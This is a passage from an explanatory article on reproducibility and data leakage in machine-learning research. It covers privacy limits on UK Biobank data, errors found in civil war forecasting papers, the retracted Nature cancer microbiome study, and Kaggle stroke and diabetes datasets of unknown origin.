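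Even then, the data may have changed because participants can withdraw. About 2,000 had fully withdrawn from UK Biobank by spring 2026, and another 158 had confirmed a full or partial withdrawal by 22 May, after the listings came to light. Their right to withdraw matters more than exact reproduction. Losing a few hundred of 500,000 participants would barely change most scores, but the last digits may not match. The difference could be larger for a rare disease.

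A team can send its finished model to a hospital instead of asking for the records, and the hospital's staff run it and return the scores. The Dresden test of Ian Pan's clot detector worked much like this, except that the hospital's own researchers led it. In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, competing teams sent in programs, and the organisers ran them on mammograms that the teams could not see.

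Running a model at the hospital is probably the best way to validate it externally on private records, because no patient's data have to leave. But hospital staff must install the software, convert the records to the right format and establish each patient's true diagnosis. If the model scores poorly, the outside team can't open the scans to find out why. The owner of a closed model also has to let it run on somebody else's computers, which Google would not do with its breast-screening system in 2020.

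A hospital that releases too many accuracy scores for a model can reveal information about individual patients. Suppose it reports that the model was right about 80 of 100 patients, then adds one patient and reports 81 of 101. The model must have been right about the new patient, so anyone who knows who that patient is and what the model predicted can work out the diagnosis. Hospitals can prevent this by refusing to report scores for groups that differ by only a few people.

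A team can publish synthetic data, which are artificial records in the same format as the real ones, so that others can see whether its code runs. UK Biobank allows this if researchers generate the records from published summary statistics or from simulations that don't use real individuals. Reshuffling the ID numbers of real participants does not make the data synthetic. Researchers must label the records as synthetic, explain how they made them, and avoid ID numbers that resemble real ones.

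These conditions protect privacy well, but the synthetic records they allow can't confirm a model's score, though they can help find broken code. Records made only from the average of each variable would include the right number of smokers and of people with lung cancer, but no link between smoking and cancer. A sound prediction model tested on them would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Software that learns from the real records could preserve such links, but it might also reproduce some real people's records, and UK Biobank forbids deriving synthetic data this way.

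Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked Google for a table of the model's predictions and the true outcomes, which would let outsiders recalculate the scores but not look for leakage. If the table has only these two columns, in random order, the privacy risk is small but not zero. A prediction such as 0.7318264 may belong to only one patient, so somebody with the model and that patient's other data could calculate the prediction and look up the outcome. Rounding to two decimal places would remove most of the risk, though it would create some ties and could change the AUROC slightly. UK Biobank's rules seem to forbid publishing even a table like this, because each row contains one participant's outcome. An exception for rounded predictions would help people check results a great deal and add very little risk.

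### What a model's weights can reveal

Releasing a model's weights instead of patient records can still disclose records, because some models contain them. A support vector machine, a common older type of classifier, uses a selection of the training cases to draw its boundary between sick and healthy patients. The saved model usually includes those patients' data, so publishing the file also reveals their measurements. By contrast, a risk equation with 20 coefficients, fitted to 400,000 people, has far too few numbers to store individual records.

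Neural networks lie between these extremes, since a large one may memorise unusual training cases. Even without recovering any record, an outsider can sometimes tell who was in the training set, because models tend to make more confident predictions about cases they were trained on. If a hospital trained a model to predict complications using only data from people with HIV, an outsider who had a person's test results could run them through the model, and an unusually confident prediction would suggest that the person has HIV.

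The UK Biobank committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt an AI model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data, though it reports no case of this happening. The risk is greatest with generative models, which produce new text, images or genetic sequences, because their output has the same form as the training data. It is much lower for a model that returns a single probability.

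Model weights are also hard to check at an airlock. A reviewer can see whether a table has a row for each participant, but can't tell from reading millions of weights whether they encode somebody's genome. UK Biobank's automated checker will presumably have the same difficulty. A better test would be to attack the model before its release, by trying to extract records from it or work out who was in the training set. A failed attack gives some reassurance, though a later attacker may have better methods.

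Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are identical except for one person's record. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of models it might produce,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's record can affect the result. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including the record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. If it is 1, the outcome can become at most about 2.7 times as likely. Engineers usually enforce this limit by capping how much each record can change the weights and adding random noise during training. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but reduces accuracy, and the loss tends to be worst for patients with rare conditions because the noise hides patterns that only a few records support.

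In 2025 the NIH told researchers who train generative models on its controlled-access human genomic data not to share those models outside the approved project. This is a reasonable precaution, because people can't change their genetic data, which also reveal something about their relatives. But it prevents outsiders from running the model, even when the researchers are willing to share it. The notice is about generative models, so it doesn't settle whether researchers may share an ordinary risk predictor.

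If a model's weights are too risky to publish, their owners could keep them on the same secure platform as the records. Approved researchers could then test the model with little added risk, because they can already see the data it might reveal. This would let outsiders reproduce a UK Biobank result and check it for leakage. It would not help a hospital that wants to try the model on its own patients, unless the hospital could send those patients' records to the platform.

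## Civil war forecasting: errors found because code and data were public

Political scientists who forecast civil wars can usually publish all their data, because it describes countries rather than patients. They use facts such as a country's income, its terrain and whether it is a democracy to try to predict whether a war will break out there in a given year. In the late 2010s, several teams reported that machine learning did this far better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked those reports against the published code and data and found that all of them depended on leakage.

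### Four papers and their errors

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, started from 124 papers published between 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and measured performance on separate test data, and 12 of the 15 had released their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

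Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. As one input increases, the predicted risk can therefore only rise or only fall. A random forest can also learn that the risk is low within a narrow band of values and higher on either side. That flexibility helps when the pattern is real, but the model can also learn patterns that researchers accidentally create when they process the data.

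| Paper | Error | Best complex model, reported and corrected | Best logistic regression, reported and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | Filled in missing values across training and test data together | 0.94, then 0.64 | 0.90, then 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | Reused the filled-in dataset | 0.91, then 0.75 | 0.77, then 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | Reused the filled-in dataset | 0.94, then 0.82 | 0.80, then 0.81 |
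| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | Used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs | 99.0%, then 97.4% | 98.7%, then 97.2% |

The scores are AUROCs, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of correct predictions.

Muchlinski and colleagues tested their random forest on 896 entries, 19 of which recorded the outbreak of a war. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values. The team filled the gaps by imputation, a common practice that estimates missing values from the ones present. But they ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcomes among the values it could use.

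The program therefore filled in different numbers for countries that went to war and countries that stayed at peace. For example, the real training figures for agricultural exports as a share of the economy overlapped considerably between war and peace, but the filled-in figures did not overlap at all. In the test set, the figures for peaceful countries clustered in a narrow band close to the one in the training set. A random forest could learn that a figure in this band meant peace, and would usually be right because the outcome had helped determine the figure.

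Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with 2,000 simulated cases, half of them wars. The only input was a random number that was on average one unit higher for wars, with a standard deviation of one. The best possible rule for such data is right about 69% of the time, but only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, if 95% of the values are missing. But when Kapoor and Narayanan deleted values at random and filled them in the way Muchlinski and colleagues had, the measured accuracy rose as they deleted more.

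Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the original result by imputing missing values using the training data alone. The random forest's AUROC fell to 0.64, slightly below the best logistic regression. Neither corrected score is a reliable measure of performance. With only 19 wars, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the 0.64 a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.78, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn against measuring performance on a dataset in which almost all values are missing. The correction removes the evidence that random forests are better, but it doesn't show which method is best.

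Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, used a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released after filling in its missing values, about 17% of the total. Filling them in had introduced leakage before the later studies divided the dataset into training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original dataset and filled in the training and test data separately, which eliminated nearly all of the complex models' advantage.

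Wang's paper was one of two published critiques of the methods used by Muchlinski and colleagues, who answered both with revised code. The imputation error was in both the original and the revised code, and neither critique had mentioned it.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen wrote mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions, but they also tried their method on civil wars. Their inputs included other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress in each country, and the length of the war, which was blank unless a war had begun. Without inputs like these, which gave away whether there was a war, their best model was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before. They had compared their model with a much weaker rule, always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

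### Why reading the papers was not enough

According to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Muchlinski and colleagues did not report how much of their test set was missing. If a paper says only that the researchers filled in missing values with a random forest, they could have followed either the right procedure or the wrong one. To tell which, a reader has to check the code to see which rows they gave to the program.

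For the two papers that reused the dataset, the code alone could not reveal the error, because it was already in the dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan had to compare the file with the dataset from which Muchlinski and colleagues had made it. For Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's paper, they needed the documentation that explains input names such as "sdwars" and "colonset".

Kapoor and Narayanan, who knew what leakage looks like, found the errors by reading the code line by line. Rerunning the code would not have exposed them. Kapoor and Narayanan got an AUROC of 0.95 for the random forest that Muchlinski and colleagues had reported at 0.94, although their results for two of the older models differed from the published figures by 0.07 and 0.09. They matched the AUROCs in the next two papers to two decimal places. In that sense the reproductions succeeded, and an AI agent told to match the published numbers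 would also have reported success. Kapoor and Narayanan still call the findings irreproducible, because their definition also requires the analysis to be correct.

Muchlinski and colleagues had not released the script that filled in missing values in their training data. In 777 rows of the released file, the outcome is "peace" where the original dataset has no outcome, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not work out why. They also could not check the three papers that lacked complete code and data. Since nobody could look for the same errors in those papers, the findings do not show that open papers contain more errors than closed ones.

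The code and data also revealed a weakness unrelated to leakage. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without giving a margin of error or testing whether the differences could be due to chance. A paper by Blair and Sambanis, for example, reported an AUROC of 0.85 for a model based on political theory. Its test set had 15,744 rows but only 11 outbreaks of war, so the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four models it was meant to outperform.

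### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into three groups, with eight types in all. In the table, the examples about blood-pressure drugs, tissue samples and autism come from studies they cite, and the others are invented.

| Group | Type | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean split between training and test data | No test set | A team measures how well a model predicts deaths among the patients it was trained on |
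| | Processing all the data together | A team copies its few cancer cases to balance the data and only then divides the patients, so copies of one case land in both sets |
| | Choosing inputs on all the data | A team picks the genes most strongly linked to a cancer in all its patients, then tests the model on some of them |
| | Duplicates | A team merges two X-ray collections that share some images |
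| Illegitimate inputs | Stand-ins for the outcome | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data that differ from the population the claim concerns | Testing on the past | A team trains a model on admissions from 2022 and tests it on admissions from 2019 |
| | Related cases in both sets | A model is meant to predict gene mutations in new patients, but the tissue samples in its test set come from patients in its training set |
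| | Unrepresentative test set | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Whether an input is legitimate depends on the model's purpose. A list of blood-pressure drugs is a good input for predicting strokes but useless for diagnosing high blood pressure, because a doctor who has prescribed the drugs already knows the diagnosis. Software can't tell from the data whether an input is legitimate, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the inputs.

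Related cases can be hard to spot. For example, patients treated by the same doctor or scanned on the same machine may resemble each other in ways unrelated to their disease. The near-copies in AlphaFold 3's test data were a problem of this kind.

Kapoor and Narayanan count an unrepresentative test set as leakage because, like other leakage, it makes scores too high. This stretches the term, since the model gets no information that it shouldn't have, and they acknowledge that earlier work did not count it. The Dresden test of the clot detector might qualify, since the researchers left out patients with ambiguous radiology reports. A programmer can remove the copied cancer cases in an afternoon, but no change to the code can supply borderline patients whom a study never enrolled.

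### How pure noise can look predictive

In a standard statistics textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show how much damage choosing a model's inputs using all the data can do. They generate 50 imaginary patients, give half one label and half the other, and assign each patient 5,000 random numbers as measurements. The measurements have no connection with the labels, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new patients.

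The researchers estimate the error by cross-validation, which is common when there are few patients. They split the patients into five groups of ten, train a model on four groups and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until every group has been the test set once. The model gives each test patient the label of the most similar training patient.

| | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Pick the 100 measurements most correlated with the label in all 50 patients | Set aside ten patients |
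| Step 2 | Set aside ten patients | Pick the 100 measurements most correlated with the label in the other 40 |
| Step 3 | Train on the other 40 | Train on the same 40 |
| Step 4 | Test on the ten | Test on the ten |
| Estimated error after all five rounds | 3% | About 50% |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. Among 50 patients, a random measurement will typically have a correlation with the label of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{49} \approx \pm 0.14$. With 5,000 random measurements, the top 100 correlations will all be above about 0.29 by luck.

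Part of that luck is in the ten patients later used as the test set. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman found that the chosen measurements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the label in those patients, when it should have been zero. A hundred such weak correlations together produce a nearly perfect score. If the researchers set the ten patients aside before choosing the measurements, the average correlation among them is about zero.

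The two versions differ only in the order of the first two steps. With either version, the team could accurately write in its methods section that it selected 100 measurements and estimated the error by cross-validation.

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* illustrates this mistake for students with a cancer classifier built by picking the 20 most significant of 1,000 gene measurements before cross-validating. Researchers have made the mistake with real data too. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 paper in which Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined analyses with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of inputs. The reported error rates were close to zero, but on samples held out from the start they were 15 to 20 percentage points higher. In one case, the faulty procedure gave an error of zero even after Ambroise and McLachlan scrambled the labels.

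Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman make an exception for processing that doesn't use the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 measurements that vary most. They think researchers can safely do this on all the data together. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this. The bias is probably much smaller than in the noise example, but dividing the data first takes little effort, so that seems the better habit.

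### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which other researchers had found leakage. Their 2023 paper listed 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The Princeton University list, last updated in May 2024, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 sources. Many of the fields are medical. One review found faults in 39 of 50 radiology papers, another in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, and a third in 3 of 15 papers in general medicine.

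The total is a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same mistake, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not search for it systematically. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed errors like the four in civil war forecasting.

The list doesn't show what proportion of studies have leakage, because researchers tend to review areas where they already suspect trouble. A single review of papers that predict court decisions accounts for 156 of the 648, almost a quarter. Seven of the 41 sources concern only one faulty paper each, and many others don't give the number of papers they examined. Among the sources that do, the share of papers with faults ranges from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two other reviews. The list also doesn't record how much leakage inflated each score, which may have been only slightly in some papers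 and enough to account for the entire result in others.

### A cancer test built on empty data

One of the best-known medical cases began in March 2020, when Poore, Kopylova and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* in *Nature*. They searched for microbes in genetic data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour and tissue samples, and reported that most types of cancer have their own microbial signature. Most of their models identified the type of cancer with 95% to 100% accuracy, and some needed only the microbial DNA in a blood sample.

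The team had released its code and its counts of microbial DNA, and other researchers could get the original genetic data from the Atlas. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) used all three in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. They had become suspicious because the models relied on organisms that live in places such as the deep sea and had never been found in people.

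Gihawi and colleagues found that most of the supposed microbial DNA was human. Sequencing machines produce millions of short pieces of DNA, called reads, which software then matches against a database of known genomes. The database in the *Nature* study left out the human genome but included thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some of them contaminated with human DNA, so the software matched human reads to bacteria. In one bladder tumour, the original study counted 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found one.

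Gihawi and colleagues also found leakage. Poore and colleagues had normalized their counts to remove differences between the laboratories that processed the samples, but this somehow introduced information about the samples' cancer types. For example, no adrenal tumour contained any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the identical value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low. The virus became the most important input for identifying adrenal cancer.

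Gihawi and colleagues selected microbes and samples for which every original count was zero, so the original counts gave a model nothing to learn from. They then ran the original team's own code on the normalized values for 66 of these microbes in 12,803 tumours. Across 32 types of cancer, the models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 did at least as well as the published ones. This test repeated the textbook's noise demonstration on a real study, and it would have been impossible without the normalized data and the code.

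The original team disagreed in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), replying that they had never given their normalization software the cancer types. They found that, within individual sequencing centres, models trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalized counts. They also found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and noted that some of their critics' tools did not exist in 2020. When they repeated the analysis with cleaner methods, they still found a signature for each type of cancer.

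Some of this is reasonable, particularly the point about the tools. But the raw counts were full of misidentified human DNA, so a model that does well on them is weak evidence of microbes. The reply also doesn't explain how a table of zeros could produce an accurate cancer test. *Nature* sent the dispute to expert reviewers, who found that the evidence no longer supported some of the paper's conclusions. The journal retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with all the authors' agreement, as Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports. Rob Knight, who led the research, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. A later recount of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*,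 again found that many of the original counts were more than 1,000 times too high.

The correction took more than four years. Gihawi and colleagues posted their first version in July 2023, over three years after the original paper, and the retraction took almost another 11 months. By then the study had 610 citations and had helped launch a company, Micronoma. Public data made the correction possible, but someone still had to become suspicious and spend months on the work.

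Public data also spread the error, because more than a dozen studies had reused the team's processed counts, much as Colaresi, Mahmood and Wang had reused the filled-in civil war dataset. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of these studies in 2025 after they reanalysed their data and could not reproduce their original results (*Retraction Note*; the date is from *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*). Another journal attached a warning to a study of adrenal cancer while its authors redid the analysis (*Expression of Concern*, 2024). Teams that release processed data should also release the unprocessed data and the script, so that later users can check the processing.

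### What a checklist can catch

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" to accompany their paper. The first eight of its 21 questions cover basic details of the paper and its scientific claims, and most of the others are about how the authors avoided a particular kind of leakage. For example, authors must explain how they kept training and test data apart during each processing step, and why each input would be available in real use. Peer reviewers rarely have time to rerun code, but they could read a few pages of answers.

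REFORMS, a broader checklist that Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024, has 32 questions in eight sections. It covers leakage as well as a study's goals, data quality, code, margins of error and the limits of its claims. Nine of the 12 civil war papers reported no margins of error.

Kapoor and Narayanan tested the info sheet on the four faulty papers and concluded that it would have detected the leakage in each. But they already knew the errors, so this is weaker evidence than a trial on new papers would be. The sheet would probably have worked best for Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, since it is hard to justify using the number of wars in progress to predict war. Muchlinski and colleagues might have noticed their mistake while describing the imputation, or a reviewer might have.

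Colaresi, Mahmood and Wang are less convincing examples. They could have honestly answered every question about their own processing without mentioning a step another team had done. The cancer researchers would probably have passed as well, because they believed their normalization could not depend on the type of cancer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a wrong answer can give reviewers false assurance, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

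Authors can catch some errors they would otherwise miss by scrambling the outcomes, rerunning the whole analysis and checking whether the AUROC falls to about 0.5. This would have exposed the problem with Muchlinski and colleagues' imputation, which would have filled in values to suit the scrambled outcomes just as it did the real ones. The test works only if the scrambling comes before the first processing step. If researchers scramble the labels after a faulty normalization, the artificial marks it left in the data no longer match the labels, and the analysis appears sound. Sepich-Poore and colleagues report that their models did badly on scrambled labels, as they should, but this is reassuring only if they scrambled the labels before any processing.

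Scrambling would not have revealed the error in Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's paper, because their stand-ins for the outcome would have stopped matching it and the score would have fallen as expected. The checklist's question about each input works better for that kind of error. Authors could do both checks in a day or two without releasing anything.

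## The Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets: public data of unknown origin

Gihawi and colleagues could expose the errors in the cancer study because they had access to the original genetic data. Nobody can make the same check on two popular tables of medical records, one for predicting stroke and the other for predicting diabetes, because their sources are unknown. Both tables are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 peer-reviewed prediction studies based on them.

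### Nine questions without an answer

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, came across the two datasets while looking for data for prediction models. He wondered where they came from and found "no information at all", he said in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. He and his colleagues chose these two because researchers used them so widely even though their origin was unknown. Because the datasets were chosen deliberately, they can't show how many of Kaggle's other datasets have the same problem.

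The team assessed both tables on nine items about data provenance from the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, and both scored zero. According to Medical Insider's *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (2026), the items cover where, when, why, how and by whom the data were collected, which patients the sample includes, and how the records were checked. ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026) also lists ethical approval.

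The person who uploaded the stroke table had warned that its source was private and that the data were for teaching, not research. The uploader of the diabetes table said the records came from several healthcare providers but refused to name them. Patient privacy is a poor reason to withhold the names, since MIMIC and UK Biobank protect their patients and still explain where their records came from.

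The datasets also lack basic definitions. The stroke dataset does not separate strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding, nor does the diabetes dataset separate type 1 from type 2. Some laboratory values have no units.

### Signs that the records may not be real

The stroke table has 5,110 records and 12 columns, and the diabetes table has exactly 100,000 records and nine columns. Gibson and colleagues found several oddities in them, which Medical Insider describes. Most could have an innocent explanation, though neither uploader gave one:

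| Table | Oddity | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Only 0.3% of values are missing, nearly all of them body mass index (BMI) | Hospital records usually have many gaps | Somebody removed incomplete records |
| Stroke | Glucose values change abruptly after a certain group of ID numbers | A patient's ID number should not predict glucose | Somebody joined records from two sources |
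| Stroke | Nobody is older than 82 | Strokes are common above that age | Somebody capped the ages for privacy |
| Diabetes | 6,939 rows are exact duplicates | Two patients rarely match on everything | With few columns and coarse values, some real patients would match |
| Diabetes | Nearly 30,000 people have a BMI between 27 and 28 | BMI normally varies much more smoothly | Somebody filled gaps with the average |
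| Diabetes | Glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, each take 18 values at most | Real laboratories report many more | Somebody rounded or grouped the results |

An early version of the study, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026), concluded that the tables were "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The published abstract says only that nobody could verify their authenticity. The milder wording seems right, because the oddities show that somebody processed the records heavily, but not necessarily that anybody invented them. This makes little difference to whether doctors should rely on the resulting models, because researchers who want to advise doctors need positive evidence that the patients in their data exist.

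### How far the tables spread

To trace the tables, the team searched for publications that mentioned them and found 653. After removing conference abstracts, theses, preprints and other unsuitable material, they had 125 peer-reviewed papers by authors in 32 countries. Of these, 103 used the stroke table, 20 used the diabetes table and one used both. The remaining paper, also about stroke, had already been retracted.

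On average, the papers reported less than one of the nine provenance items that TRIPOD+AI asks for, or about 7%. Some named a source for the stroke table, but their claims conflicted. Retraction Watch lists the sources they named, including clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on the study, thinks most of these authors were "clearly lying". Some may instead have copied a claim without checking it, but most of the claims must be wrong.

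About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Eighty-six review articles cited the models. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", since few readers of a review check what data each study used.

Gibson and colleagues report evidence of clinical use for three models, but it seems thin. Retraction Watch describes one paper that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These are the authors' own statements, and the first is only a plan. They justify asking the hospitals what happened, but they don't establish that any patient's treatment changed.

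The patent, which covers a medical device and belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, is also weak evidence of use. It cites one of the models, but a patent can cite work that the device doesn't use. No policy document cited any of the studies. The more direct risk to the public may come from the 11 models that their authors built into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke-risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic wrote about them.

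### Why held-out records cannot reveal the fault

Results from the stroke table are not evidence about patients, because the origin of its data is unknown. This is true even if researchers publish their code, link to the data, and an outsider who reruns the study gets exactly the same AUROC. It is also true if they set aside test records before any processing, which avoids most kinds of leakage, and the model does well on those records.

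When researchers split a table at random into training and test records, both sets contain the same patterns, whether those came from patients or from a computer program. The test score measures how well the model learned those patterns, but it can't show whether they also exist among patients in a clinic.

Suppose somebody invents 10,000 patient records, half of them with high glucose, and labels 20% of that half and 5% of the others as having had a stroke. A model trained on 8,000 of the records will learn to flag high glucose. On the other 2,000, it will have a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 54%. For a model that gives only a yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.67.

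Suppose that among real patients the stroke rates are 6% with high glucose and 5% without. The same model would have a sensitivity of about 55%, a specificity of about 50% and an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The researchers could not discover this from the invented file, and a larger test set drawn from it would only make their estimate of 0.67 more precise.

Scrambling the outcomes wouldn't reveal invented data either, though it would have exposed the imputation error in civil war forecasting. It would break the invented link between glucose and stroke, so the score would fall to 0.5, as it would with real data.

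A model trained on invented records might even work, because whoever invented them probably knew that older people have more strokes. But the model would only have learned what the inventor already believed, and its score on those records would not be evidence that the belief is true.

External validation on real patients could expose a useless model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one good external result is not enough, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. The validation data must also be independent of the training data. The *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), uploaded in January 2026 to Mendeley Data, another public repository, has columns that match those of the Kaggle stroke table. If it is a copy, a team could train a model on one file, test it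 on the same data in the other, and report a successful external validation.

Real records can have the same problem if somebody invented the labels. More than a dozen papers since 2023 report that AI can predict blood type from a fingerprint with high accuracy. Researchers in Australia found that the images seem to come from a collection that never recorded blood types, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). A model would score close to guessing if the images were unrelated and the labels random, so something other than blood type presumably connects the images with their labels. For example, somebody may have processed the images differently for each label, or copies of the same print may be in both the training and test sets.

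### Retractions and the defence from popularity

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 papers that used the two tables, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson and Barnett work. In May, Retraction Watch reported that Springer Nature had published 11 of the papers, MDPI 11 and Elsevier nine. Springer Nature and MDPI said they were investigating, and Elsevier said it would investigate. Gibson and Barnett want journals to attach a warning to every paper that used the tables.

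At least four of the retractions were in Springer Nature's journal *Scientific Reports*. According to the retraction note for a stroke paper by Hassan, Ramzan and colleagues, the authors could not provide further information about where the data came from or how accurate they were. The editors did not have to prove that the records were fake. That standard is sensible because only the authors had claimed that the data were good enough for medical research.

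All five of those authors disagreed with the retraction. In the note on a paper by El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues, three of the five authors disagreed, and in the note on a paper by Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, both did. A fourth note, from June, concerns a paper by Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues on both diabetes and stroke.

Naeem Ramzan had earlier defended his team's paper by citing 25 other articles that used the same dataset and calling it a commonly accepted resource. Use by other researchers would be some evidence that the data were reliable if any of them had checked the source, but none could have. In July another team defended using the stroke table in a preprint, arguing that more than 100 articles had already used it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that the team took that figure from Gibson and Barnett's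 work.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe where data come from. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" for developing and comparing methods, but not as primary evidence for medical research. QUT's researchers want both tables removed, but Kaggle said neither broke its terms and left the stroke table online.

Kaggle's distinction is reasonable. Students can practise on invented records, and researchers can use them to compare the speed of two algorithms. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* sets an honest example by stating that its 1,000 public records may be real, partly synthetic or entirely synthetic, and by treating them only as a benchmark for methods. But Kaggle could make such honest use much more likely by prominently labelling every medical dataset without a verified source. It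 also gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, whether or not they document the source.

Nobody knows yet how widespread the problem is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covered 213 studies. Kaggle collections were the most common source of data, and 16 of the studies did not name their dataset. Some Kaggle datasets have good documentation, so these figures show only how much may need checking. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 of the site's datasets.

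### The stroke photographs

Kaggle did remove a different stroke dataset, a collection of 1,024 photographs of faces. According to *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* by the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026), the uploader had gathered the pictures from Google Images for an experiment in generating images. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. Others showed infants and celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo.

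A team in Egypt used the collection to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in December 2025 and retracted it on 29 June 2026, partly because nobody could confirm the diagnoses. The journal also took down the text to protect the people in the pictures.

Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but that did not get it removed. He then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, and the journal complained to Kaggle about copyright. By July the collection was gone. Nobody knows who owns the records in the two tables, so a copyright complaint won't work for them unless somebody can show ownership.

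### What a reader can check in an hour

Publishers' software does not do this job. After an earlier scandal over photographs of children with unverified autism labels, Springer Nature said that its automatic filters look for problems such as plagiarism and can't recognise a sham dataset, Medical Brief reports. The publisher expects editors and reviewers to notice. They could do most of the following in an hour, with the file and a spreadsheet or a short script:

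| Check | What it would have shown here |
|---|---|
| Read the original download page, including any limits on use | The stroke table's source was private, and its uploader had advised against research |
| Look for a named institution, collection dates, selection rules and ethical approval | Neither table had them |
| See how three or four other papers describe the source | They contradicted one another |
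| Look up the definition and unit of each column | The type of stroke or diabetes was missing, as were some units |
| Count duplicates, missing values and distinct values | Thousands of duplicates and very few gaps |
| Plot each measurement against the ID number | The sudden change in glucose |
| For images, look at a sample and run a reverse image search | Celebrities and other people's published photographs |

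The first two checks matter most and need no statistics. For example, in *Data from: Detecting diabetic retinopathy through machine learning on electronic health record data*, Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi (2026) give their names and employers, so readers can contact them with questions. They describe 40,631 patients with diabetes seen at a large urban public health system between January 2015 and December 2017. They also released the data both before and after filling in missing values, so readers can check how they did it.

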